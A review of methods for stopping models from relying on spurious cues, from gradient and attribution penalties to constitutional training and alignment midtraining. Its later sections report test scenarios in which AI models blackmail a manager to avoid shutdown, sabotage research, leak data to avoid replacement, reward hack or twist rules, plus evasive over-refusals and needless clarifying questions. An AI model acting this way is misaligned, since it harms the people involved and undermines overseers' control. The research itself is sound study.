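Over all 1,000 reviews, the model that uses the mark has a first term of about 119 and a second term of about 7,400. A model that uses only the content has a first term of 325 and a second term of zero, so its total is much lower. If λ₁ is only 0.01, the total for the model that uses the mark is about 193, which is lower than the other model's 325.

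With λ₁ = 1 and the third term left out, the best model gives the exclamation mark a weight of about 0.125, so the mark multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1.13 instead of 19. The weight never reaches zero, because a very small weight adds almost no penalty and still reduces errors a little.

The penalty is smaller for "The soup was cold!", even though the exclamation mark is misleading in that review. The factor (1 − 2p)² grows with the model's confidence, so a model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident in all its predictions.

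A linear model is an easy case because the exclamation mark has the same weight everywhere. A neural network could respond to the curve (3m − m³)/2 instead of to m. This curve equals 1 at m = 1 and −1 at m = −1, and its slope is zero at both points. Replacing m with the curve leaves every prediction on the 1,000 reviews unchanged but reduces the penalty from 7,400 to zero. This is possible because the gradient measures the effect of a very small change in m, while m is always either 1 or −1 in the reviews.

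### The decoy experiments

Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored 99.6% on the training images with squares but only 55% on the test images. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

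Another experiment combined flower measurements with unrelated breast tumour measurements, and both sets predicted the label. The network was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they trained it with a penalty on those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The developer doesn't have to mark every example. A network trained on small coloured images that two rules fitted equally well always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Penalising its reliance on the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Just 50 marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

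Choosing λ₁ is hard because ordinary validation data can favour the value at which the model relies most on the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal. A value off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger one made the model's predictions no better than chance.

They also proposed a version for developers who don't know the cue. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model. On the decoy digits, the second model reached normal accuracy even though nobody had marked the squares as irrelevant by hand. Repeating the process produces more models, and someone still has to decide which one relies on the right features. Later models partly went back to using the squares.

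### Penalising groups of features

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits the model's raw score for a class into a part from a chosen group of features and a part from everything else. The paper's method, CDEP, penalises the difference between the first part and a target, usually zero. CDEP can therefore penalise a whole region or a combination of features, and it needs less memory because training doesn't have to compute the gradient of a gradient.

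They tested it on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, such as a plaster, and none of the cancerous images did. The table gives results on test images without patches. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
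| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, after deleting images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |

CDEP did best, but deleting the affected images gave more than half of its improvement without any explanation method. The comparison with the gradient penalty may be unfair, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try fewer settings when training with it.

CDEP only partly worked when the cue and the intended feature occupied the same pixels. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted at test time. Models trained normally or with the gradient penalty scored 0.2%, while models trained with CDEP scored 31%. In film reviews where the inserted words "text" and "video" gave away the label, CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4% when the cue was absent.

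The target for a feature's importance can be above zero. On data about whether defendants reoffended, Rieger and colleagues trained a model to give race more importance, so that it could learn how the other features differ between groups. The share of Black defendants whom the model wrongly marked as likely to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the model reduced the share for Black defendants only to 44%.

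### Wrong hints that helped as much as right ones

Better accuracy after a correction doesn't prove that the correction worked as intended. For example, models that answer questions about images often pick the most common answer to that type of question without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset makes this detectable because the most common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

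Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the model's attributions to favour the image regions that people consider relevant. Both had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions the model learned to favour | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
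| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random hints were not statistically significant. The model trained with relevant hints and each model trained with wrong hints were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training simply made the models worse at fitting the training data, including its common answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Fitting the common answers less closely helps only when the test set has different ones. On a related dataset where the common answers stayed the same, the relevant hints lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

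To test this account, they dropped the hints and added a term that pushed the model's score for every answer towards zero. With the term applied to a fixed 1% of the training examples, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CPv2, about as well as with either method.

The relevant hints improved the attributions somewhat, but the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

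### Two replies

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) argue in *VisFIS* that human hints can work if training uses them in more ways. Besides training the model to match human attributions, their method trains it to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, and to give unimportant regions no weight. This improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test data. Unlike the gains from HINT and SCR, the improvement disappeared when the hints were random.

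Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame the data. These models work from a list of objects that another system has detected, often wrongly, rather than from the raw image. In their dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with a list that contained everything needed to answer them. A hint could therefore point the model to a "cow" that the detector had recorded as something else.

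They corrected the objects in the training data and tested the models on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Method | Original training objects | Corrected training objects |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| AttAlign (aligns attention weights) | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Accurate inputs made the hints more useful, as Reich and Schultz expected. But correcting the objects raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any hints, slightly more than VisFIS added after the correction. HINT and SCR each added less than two points, so the reply supports the general idea of using hints more than it supports the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues had criticised.

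### Better attributions without better diagnoses

If correcting a model's attributions corrects its decisions, the models with the best attributions should also do best when the cue changes. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this with three datasets in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

The first set of images was artificial. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell how many. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing. Networks trained in the ordinary way had a test AUC of zero. On these images, networks whose attributions focused more on the crosses also classified more accurately.

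The other two used chest X-rays. In one, the model had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the positive training images came from one hospital's collection. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from the same side of the body. The researchers reversed both links in the test data.

The table compares five ways of training. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to the one by Ross and colleagues. ActDiff trains the network to have the same internal activity for an image and a copy with the pixels outside the relevant region shuffled. The last method trains on the shuffled copies. Overlap measures how well the pixels with the highest attribution match the relevant region, where 1 is a perfect match.

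| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC but the worst overlap. On the heart task, training on shuffled copies gave the best AUC, but the maps showed that these networks relied on the patient's shoulder even more than ordinarily trained networks did. No method came close to the AUC of ordinary training on data without the cue, which was 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia.

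The corrections could also worsen performance on data without a cue, where ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

A likely explanation is that the cue was also present inside the mask. Taking an X-ray from the other side changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders, so a network can recognise the view from the lungs alone. Viviano and colleagues mention this possibility, and also caution that they used small datasets with large shifts. The same difficulty arises with language models. A developer can mask an exclamation mark, but not the length of an answer, because length has no specific position in the text.

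Ying and colleagues add another explanation, which is that an attribution can look right to a person (be plausible) without describing what the model does (being faithful). They found that plausible attributions were associated with accurate predictions only when the attributions were also faithful. They also found that measures of right reasoning, including their own, predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than ordinary test accuracy did.

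### Changing the cue during training

A gradient penalty controls the effect of small changes in the cue, but the developer usually cares about large ones. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, keep the human mask and use it to decide which parts of the input to change. For an input x with label y and mask m, they minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y),

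where ℓ is the ordinary loss, f is the model, and the maximum covers all changes ε up to a chosen size. The model has to give the right label even after the most harmful change to the features it should ignore. This amounts to making cue-changing counterexamples automatically.

The theoretical argument is that a function can have zero slope with respect to the cue at every training example and still vary between them, as the curve (3m − m³)/2 does between m = −1 and m = 1. A gradient penalty rules this out only if the model is forced to be very smooth, which may also stop it from learning a complicated intended rule. Training on changed inputs limits the variation directly, and more tightly as it covers more of the possible changes.

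Heo and colleagues compared the methods on three image tasks. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random changes to the cue | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
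| Search for the most harmful change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search plus Ross and colleagues' penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On all three tasks, searching for harmful changes worked better than the gradient penalty, and random changes worked worse. Counterexamples made by scrambling the cue at random may therefore help much less than those made by searching for changes that mislead the model.

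The plant test favours changing the cue, because its images have the background replaced with a plain colour. In the decoy test, which is much harder than the original, the decoy fills half of each image and can be on either side. This probably explains why CDEP failed here after scoring 97% on a version with small squares.

The decoy result also shows why the two methods work well together. The gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to both the decoy and the digit, leaving the decoy's effect about a quarter as large as the digit's. Another method, which trains on changed inputs, reduced this ratio to 0.05 but left the network far more sensitive to the decoy in absolute terms than the penalty did.

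Heo and colleagues argue that changing the cue works less well when more features carry it. In their example, D irrelevant features each equal the label, and one good feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the cue gives the good feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90. An image in which half the pixels reveal the label is like the second case because many features carry the cue.

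Worst-group accuracy on the skin images does not show that the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. The penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%. The combined method reached 69.6% on these benign images and 70.4% on the cancerous ones.

### Turning a corrected explanation into counterexamples

The developer can also use the model's explanations to choose which counterexamples to make. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced a training loop called CAIPI that does this. The model picks an example and shows a person its prediction and explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the parts of the explanation that shouldn't count.

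CAIPI then creates several new training examples for each marked part. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) describes these as copies of the original image with the irrelevant regions randomised. If the person marks the exclamation mark and a mention of the patio in a restaurant review, and the developer wants three copies for each, CAIPI adds six reviews to the training data with the same label as the original.

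Random edits weaken a cue more slowly than edits that always reverse it. Suppose the developer adds one copy of each of the 1,000 reviews and decides at random whether each copy has an exclamation mark. The mark then agrees with the label in 1,450 of 2,000 reviews, or 72.5%. With ten random copies of each review, it still agrees in 54%. If the developer instead adds one copy of each review with the mark reversed, agreement falls to exactly 50%.

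CAIPI uses the explanation only to find the cue. The model must then classify the new examples correctly, so changing its explanation isn't enough. But a person can mark a cue only if it appears in the explanation, and an unfaithful explanation may leave it out. Teso and Kersting also warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, and suggest waiting before showing them to anyone.

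*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich et al., 2022) puts penalty and counterexample methods into one framework and benchmarks them together. Results differed markedly between tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### Pointing to the right evidence

Some recent methods focus on what the model should use. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach the right ones. They also argue that adding an explanation penalty to the ordinary loss can leave the model stuck, because the two can push the weights in opposite directions.

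The method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second feeds the network a copy of the image containing only the region a person has highlighted, then trains one extra layer to make the full image's features resemble the copy's.

Researchers trained networks to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. Highlighting the right evidence during training helped most when there was little data. With 100 training images split equally between the classes, networks trained this way scored 81.3%, compared with 62.3% for training on labels alone and 60.6% for the gradient penalty. With 1,000 images, the scores were 91.6%, 84.6% and 82.2%. The advantage disappeared when 90% of the 1,000 images belonged to one class.

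If a developer already knows the cue, Tao and Shokri think removing it and training on clean data is simpler and more effective. The skin-lesion results support this view, since deleting the images with patches worked almost as well as CDEP. Deletion is less practical when nearly every example contains the cue, as with answer length.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) automate the highlighting in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*. A language model lists visible parts that identify each class, such as a bird's long beak, and another model finds those parts in each image. Training then raises the classifier's attribution inside these regions and lowers it elsewhere, while a third loss term keeps the classifier's predictions close to its original ones. They fine-tuned image classifiers on only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes.

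On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead standard classifiers, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points for classes used in training and 8.0 points for other classes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by about 0.4 points in both cases. By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found that models improved on shifted data by getting worse on ordinary data.

The penalty on attribution to irrelevant regions seems to account for most of the accuracy gain on these photographs. With the full method, one model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1%. It still reached 24.1% without the term that raises attribution on the listed parts, but only 19.1% without the penalty. Both terms helped on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object.

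Elisha and colleagues also compared their method with older ones, all adapted to fine-tuning. On images with rotated objects, the same model scored 40.3% originally, 44.8% with Ross and colleagues' penalty, 50.7% with extra training images chosen using explanations, and 52.2% with the new method. Constraining attributions can therefore work about as well as adding data, at least in image models where the intended feature has a clear location.

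There is weaker evidence that listing parts is better than outlining the whole object. In one comparison, whole-object outlines gave 24.1% on ImageNet-A and parts gave 26.1%, but the figure for parts ranges from 24.1% to 27.8% across the paper's experiments.

### Training a model to write its reasons

With a language model, the developer can add written reasons to the training answers instead of using attributions. Suppose people explain the label of each of the 1,000 restaurant reviews, pointing out sarcasm or weighing up a mixed verdict where the simple content rule fails. Apart from a few mislabelled reviews, the written reason then predicts the label almost perfectly, while the exclamation mark predicts it only 95% of the time.

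The effect may depend on whether the model writes the label or the reason first. For a review x, label y and reason e, the two orders correspond to different products:

- Label first: P(y | x) · P(e | x, y)
- Reason first: P(e | x) · P(y | x, e)

If the model writes the label before its reasons, the exclamation mark remains just as useful for choosing the label. The model can use the mark to choose "positive" and then look through the review for something to praise. Learning to write reasons may still help indirectly, because it trains the model to represent what the review says about the meal.

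If the model writes the reason before the label, it can predict the label from the reason, and the mark adds little information. But the model must first choose between a favourable and an unfavourable reason, and in the training data the mark predicts that choice 95% of the time too. The model's reliance on the mark can therefore move from the label to the reason. Training still gives the model more cause to read the review, because the mark doesn't reveal the details in the reason, such as the diner's praise for the soup.

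According to *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning on written reasons made models more accurate on adversarial tests in several studies, including *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan and colleagues, 2023). He, Wu and colleagues also found a similar benefit from putting reasons in the prompt. But the benefit isn't dependable. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) got mixed results from training models to write reasons, and *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that on some tasks even thousands of explanations had brought little improvement.

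When written explanations do help, their content may not be the reason. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) tested this on models that identify how two things mentioned in a text are related. Randomly corrupting the explanations didn't significantly change their effect. Automatically generated text that explained nothing worked about as well as human explanations, apparently because the model benefited from extra text that training could adjust. This resembles the result with random image hints, although here the explanations were an aid to the model, which didn't have to write them.

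The content of the explanations mattered much more in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), which trained agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as finding the odd one out among several objects. Explanations unrelated to the scene did not help in any experiment. In the harder tasks, where an agent had to experiment to find the answer, only agents whose explanations matched both the scene and their own actions learned anything.

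One possible reason for the difference is that a model can already learn a good deal about relations in text from labels alone, whereas the agents learned nothing from rewards alone in the harder tasks. In the restaurant example, the model learns the wrong rule from labels alone, because that rule is 95% accurate. To test whether the reasons correct this, a developer could train a second model on the same reasons shuffled among reviews with the same label, then compare the two models on reviews with the cue reversed.

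## Do written principles generalise better than demonstrations?

Writing a reason for each of 1,000 restaurant reviews takes a long time, and each reason covers only one review. A constitution is much shorter, because a language model applies its few general principles to each case. If the trained model learns the principles themselves, it should also behave well in cases nobody thought of.

Most of the evidence on this question concerns unwanted behaviour in general, such as helping with crimes or blackmailing an engineer. None of the main experiments taught a model a principle against a known cue and then tested it with the cue reversed, so the results apply to cues such as exclamation marks or answer length only by analogy.

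### How constitutional training works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore complied with many harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm.

In the first stage, the model revises its own answers:

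1. The model answers a harmful request. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A prompt based on a randomly chosen principle asks the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking.
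4. The model criticises and rewrites the new answer in the same way, with a fresh draw from the principles each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, leaving out the principles and critiques. They add ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

The second stage replaces human judgements of harm with a model's. The newly trained assistant writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. A preference model learns to score answers by training on about 183,000 of these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

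The assistant learns only from the revised answers and scores, so it inherits any misreading of the principles that went into them, as with other verbal feedback built into training. Suppose a developer used the method on a model that rates "The soup was cold!" as positive. A good critique would lead to a corrected rating, because the diner doesn't praise anything, and that rating would become a counterexample to the link between exclamation marks and positive reviews. But if the criticising model also treated exclamation marks as a sign of enthusiasm, it might leave the rating unchanged.

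Crowdworkers found the constitutional assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. Those labels contained an unwanted cue, because earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. An earlier assistant had therefore learned to give replies such as "I can't answer that", which the constitutional assistants almost never gave. The comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional assistants, because the new crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

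With too much training, the constitutional assistants also developed stock phrases. They added reassurances like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts, or became too harsh. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Such reassurance probably tended to appear in answers that the preference model scored highly, which would make it an unwanted cue.

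Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, collected judgements under all 16 principles instead of using one throughout, and made the judgements less confident. The judging model ended up almost certain of its choice when it reasoned step by step, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In a standard preference model, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of log 99, or 4.6, while a 60% preference corresponds to log 1.5, or 0.4. The limit keeps the direction of each preference but greatly reduces the reward for any feature that happens to accompany the preferred answer. These remedies seemed to help, though the evidence is mostly an impression from reading the answers.

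Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made little difference for large models. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

### Answers that explain themselves

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether training works better when the answers also explain the model's choices. In each of their three tests, a model works in a fictional organisation and can do something unethical to protect itself or its goal. In one, it learns from emails that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time across the three tests.

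Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In a situation this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The table shows what happened when they trained the model further on different data. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

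| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios close to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts, which another model had checked to make sure the assistant never took the unethical option. Training on them reduced the problem by only a third. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's usual preference model worked even less well.

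The researchers used context distillation to get answers with more reasoning, adding an instruction to the prompt only while the model wrote its answers. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, reject deception and leave final decisions to humans. The results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

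The plain refusals included some ethical reasoning. In one, the model declines to sabotage a competing AI because doing so would compromise its integrity. The comparison is therefore between answers with little ethical reasoning and answers with a lot of it.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises them. For example, a security architect at an electricity grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier accident, and suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse. The assistant has no tools, and nobody is threatening to shut it down.

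This dataset matched one 28 times larger on tests that closely resembled the larger set. It also gave the best overall result on an older automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the tests, shows the weakness of the narrower approach. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

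### What the ablations separate

Claude wrote the advice data. It drafted a user's question, improved it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without the question-improvement step, the misalignment rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

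The final rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so this ablation doesn't separate their effects. A sharper test would keep the refusals in the first dataset and attach reasons from unrelated scenarios, like the shuffled reasons for restaurant reviews. If the model still improved, the content of the reasons couldn't explain the improvement.

The model was also given the reasons through examples, so the experiment compares two kinds of demonstration. Demonstrations that included reasons for the behaviour worked better than those that only showed it. The reasons appeared in explanations to the user, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. The training still changed the model's behaviour, so the model had learned more than a style of explanation.

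In the paper's appendix, Kutasov and colleagues also paired well-behaved answers with a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing. The prompt made the model behave worse before training, so the same answers required a larger change, and misalignment fell further. This result fits the formula that Wichers and colleagues proposed for inoculation prompting.

### Documents about the constitution

The researchers also taught models the constitution more directly. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing it, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The researchers trained models on these texts before teaching them to chat. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

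A model could memorise such documents without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the knowledge seemed to affect behaviour. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

The benefit of the documents persisted when the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to avoid harm. In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing chats containing harmful requests, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were useless for the request, but including these chats in training slightly improved behaviour on the agent tests. This works like a cue-changing edit, because if harmful requests never come with tools in training, a model can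 learn to be careful only in plain chats.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles together with demonstrations works best. They caution that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and that the methods may depend on Anthropic's own training setup. They also can't fully explain why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats.

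The researchers don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. This limit matters especially for unwanted cues. The restaurant data pose the same problem, because they favour the wrong rule.

### Same demonstrations, different principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used written principles to settle an ambiguity in the examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could have reflected a liking for affordable things or for American things.

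Before the fine-tuning, each copy trained on documents about a different set of principles. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. This step is called midtraining because it comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so both kinds of training contributed.

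This experiment comes closest to testing principles against an unwanted cue, but the cheese problem is easier than the restaurant one. Both explanations fitted the cheese demonstrations, so the documents only had to influence which one the model learned. In the restaurant data, a principle would have to overcome evidence in favour of the exclamation mark. The documents also explained the cheese preferences specifically, so the model didn't have to work out that a general principle applied to cheese.

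Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. The documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were simple conversations with a single question and answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
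| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Models also trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. But as the number of demonstrations approached 80,000, the Qwen3-32B version trained only on demonstrations with reasoning caught up, and both versions almost stopped misbehaving. This suggests that principles mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, although a harder test might still have shown a difference between the two methods.

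The researchers also compared three versions of the principles, all based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both longer versions produced better behaviour than the rules alone.

They differed more in how often a model twisted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero. A rule such as "ignore exclamation marks" might also work better with an explanation of why they mislead, but Li and colleagues didn't test rules about cues.

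### Reciting a trait before showing it

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team applied both kinds of training to Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a list of desirable traits. For midtraining, they generated discussion threads, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with those traits. For fine-tuning, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write chat answers with the relevant trait in its prompt, then removed the prompt before training.

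Each chat was a single exchange giving advice on a difficult situation. The four tests were deliberately different. In the first, the model played a therapist while another model, playing the client, pressed it over many turns to confirm a delusion. The second tested whether an agent would break constraints to meet a performance target. The third reused the threat of replacement. In the fourth, an auditing model spent five turns trying to provoke a violation of one trait.

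Fine-tuning on chats improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. But the team needed many weeks to get any benefit from midtraining, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Their first midtrained models could name the traits when asked for important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

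Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's recall of its principles and its behaviour improved together. The Gemini result shows that recall can improve first, so a developer who only asks a model about its principles may conclude too early that the training has worked. For example, a model might say that exclamation marks are irrelevant and still be influenced by them.

The team wanted the model to judge well when to act and when to ask, so they trained it on chat demonstrations in which the assistant responded to unclear requests with a question. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked "What is 1+1?".

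The examples had shown when to ask but not when to answer directly, so always asking fitted them as well as asking only when needed. C3PO uses near-scope prompts to prevent this kind of mistake. The DeepMind team suspects that midtraining documents can cause it too, if every document is about a situation that calls for the trait. Their most successful trait document explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them, though they didn't test whether this was why it succeeded.

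The team looked for such patterns before training by having a language model read batches of examples and list anything that recurred, then counting each pattern in a larger sample. Two common patterns were opening with emotional support and opening with direct agreement or disagreement. Removing the examples that opened with emotional support reduced such openings in the trained model's answers from 26% to 20%, and removing those that opened with direct agreement or disagreement reduced those openings from 52% to 41%. Neither change noticeably affected the score on the delusion test, so a test of the intended trait wouldn't have revealed that the model had picked up these habits.

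### When the effect of documents fades

Training on documents about a behaviour can also make a model worse. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented descriptions of Claude in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Some documents said Claude always reward hacks when it can, meaning it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Others said it never does this, and none of the documents demonstrated the behaviour.

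| Model | Reward hacking, no documents | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a test series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two smaller models showed only one of the two effects. The documents also changed Haiku's sycophancy, which makes this study more relevant than most to single cues. After further training on answer format alone, the "always" documents made Haiku more likely to adopt a user's political views, and the "never" documents made it less likely.

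Further training that was more realistic greatly weakened these effects. After supervised training on Anthropic's usual data, the documents no longer had a significant effect on political sycophancy.

The "never" documents reduced reward hacking in the largest model, but they also led it to reason about maximising reward in 2.2% of its answers, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents that describe following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward. The model had learned the recommended behaviour along with a poor reason for it, and that reason would support cheating whenever cheating earned more reward.

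OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment with more discouraging results, using a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. All three copies then learned mathematical reasoning and coding, without any safety training.

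On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order. On chat tests that were less like the documents, the copies trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs behaved similarly in most cases. Both did as well as or better than the copy trained without documents. On agent tests, such as coding tasks the copies could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

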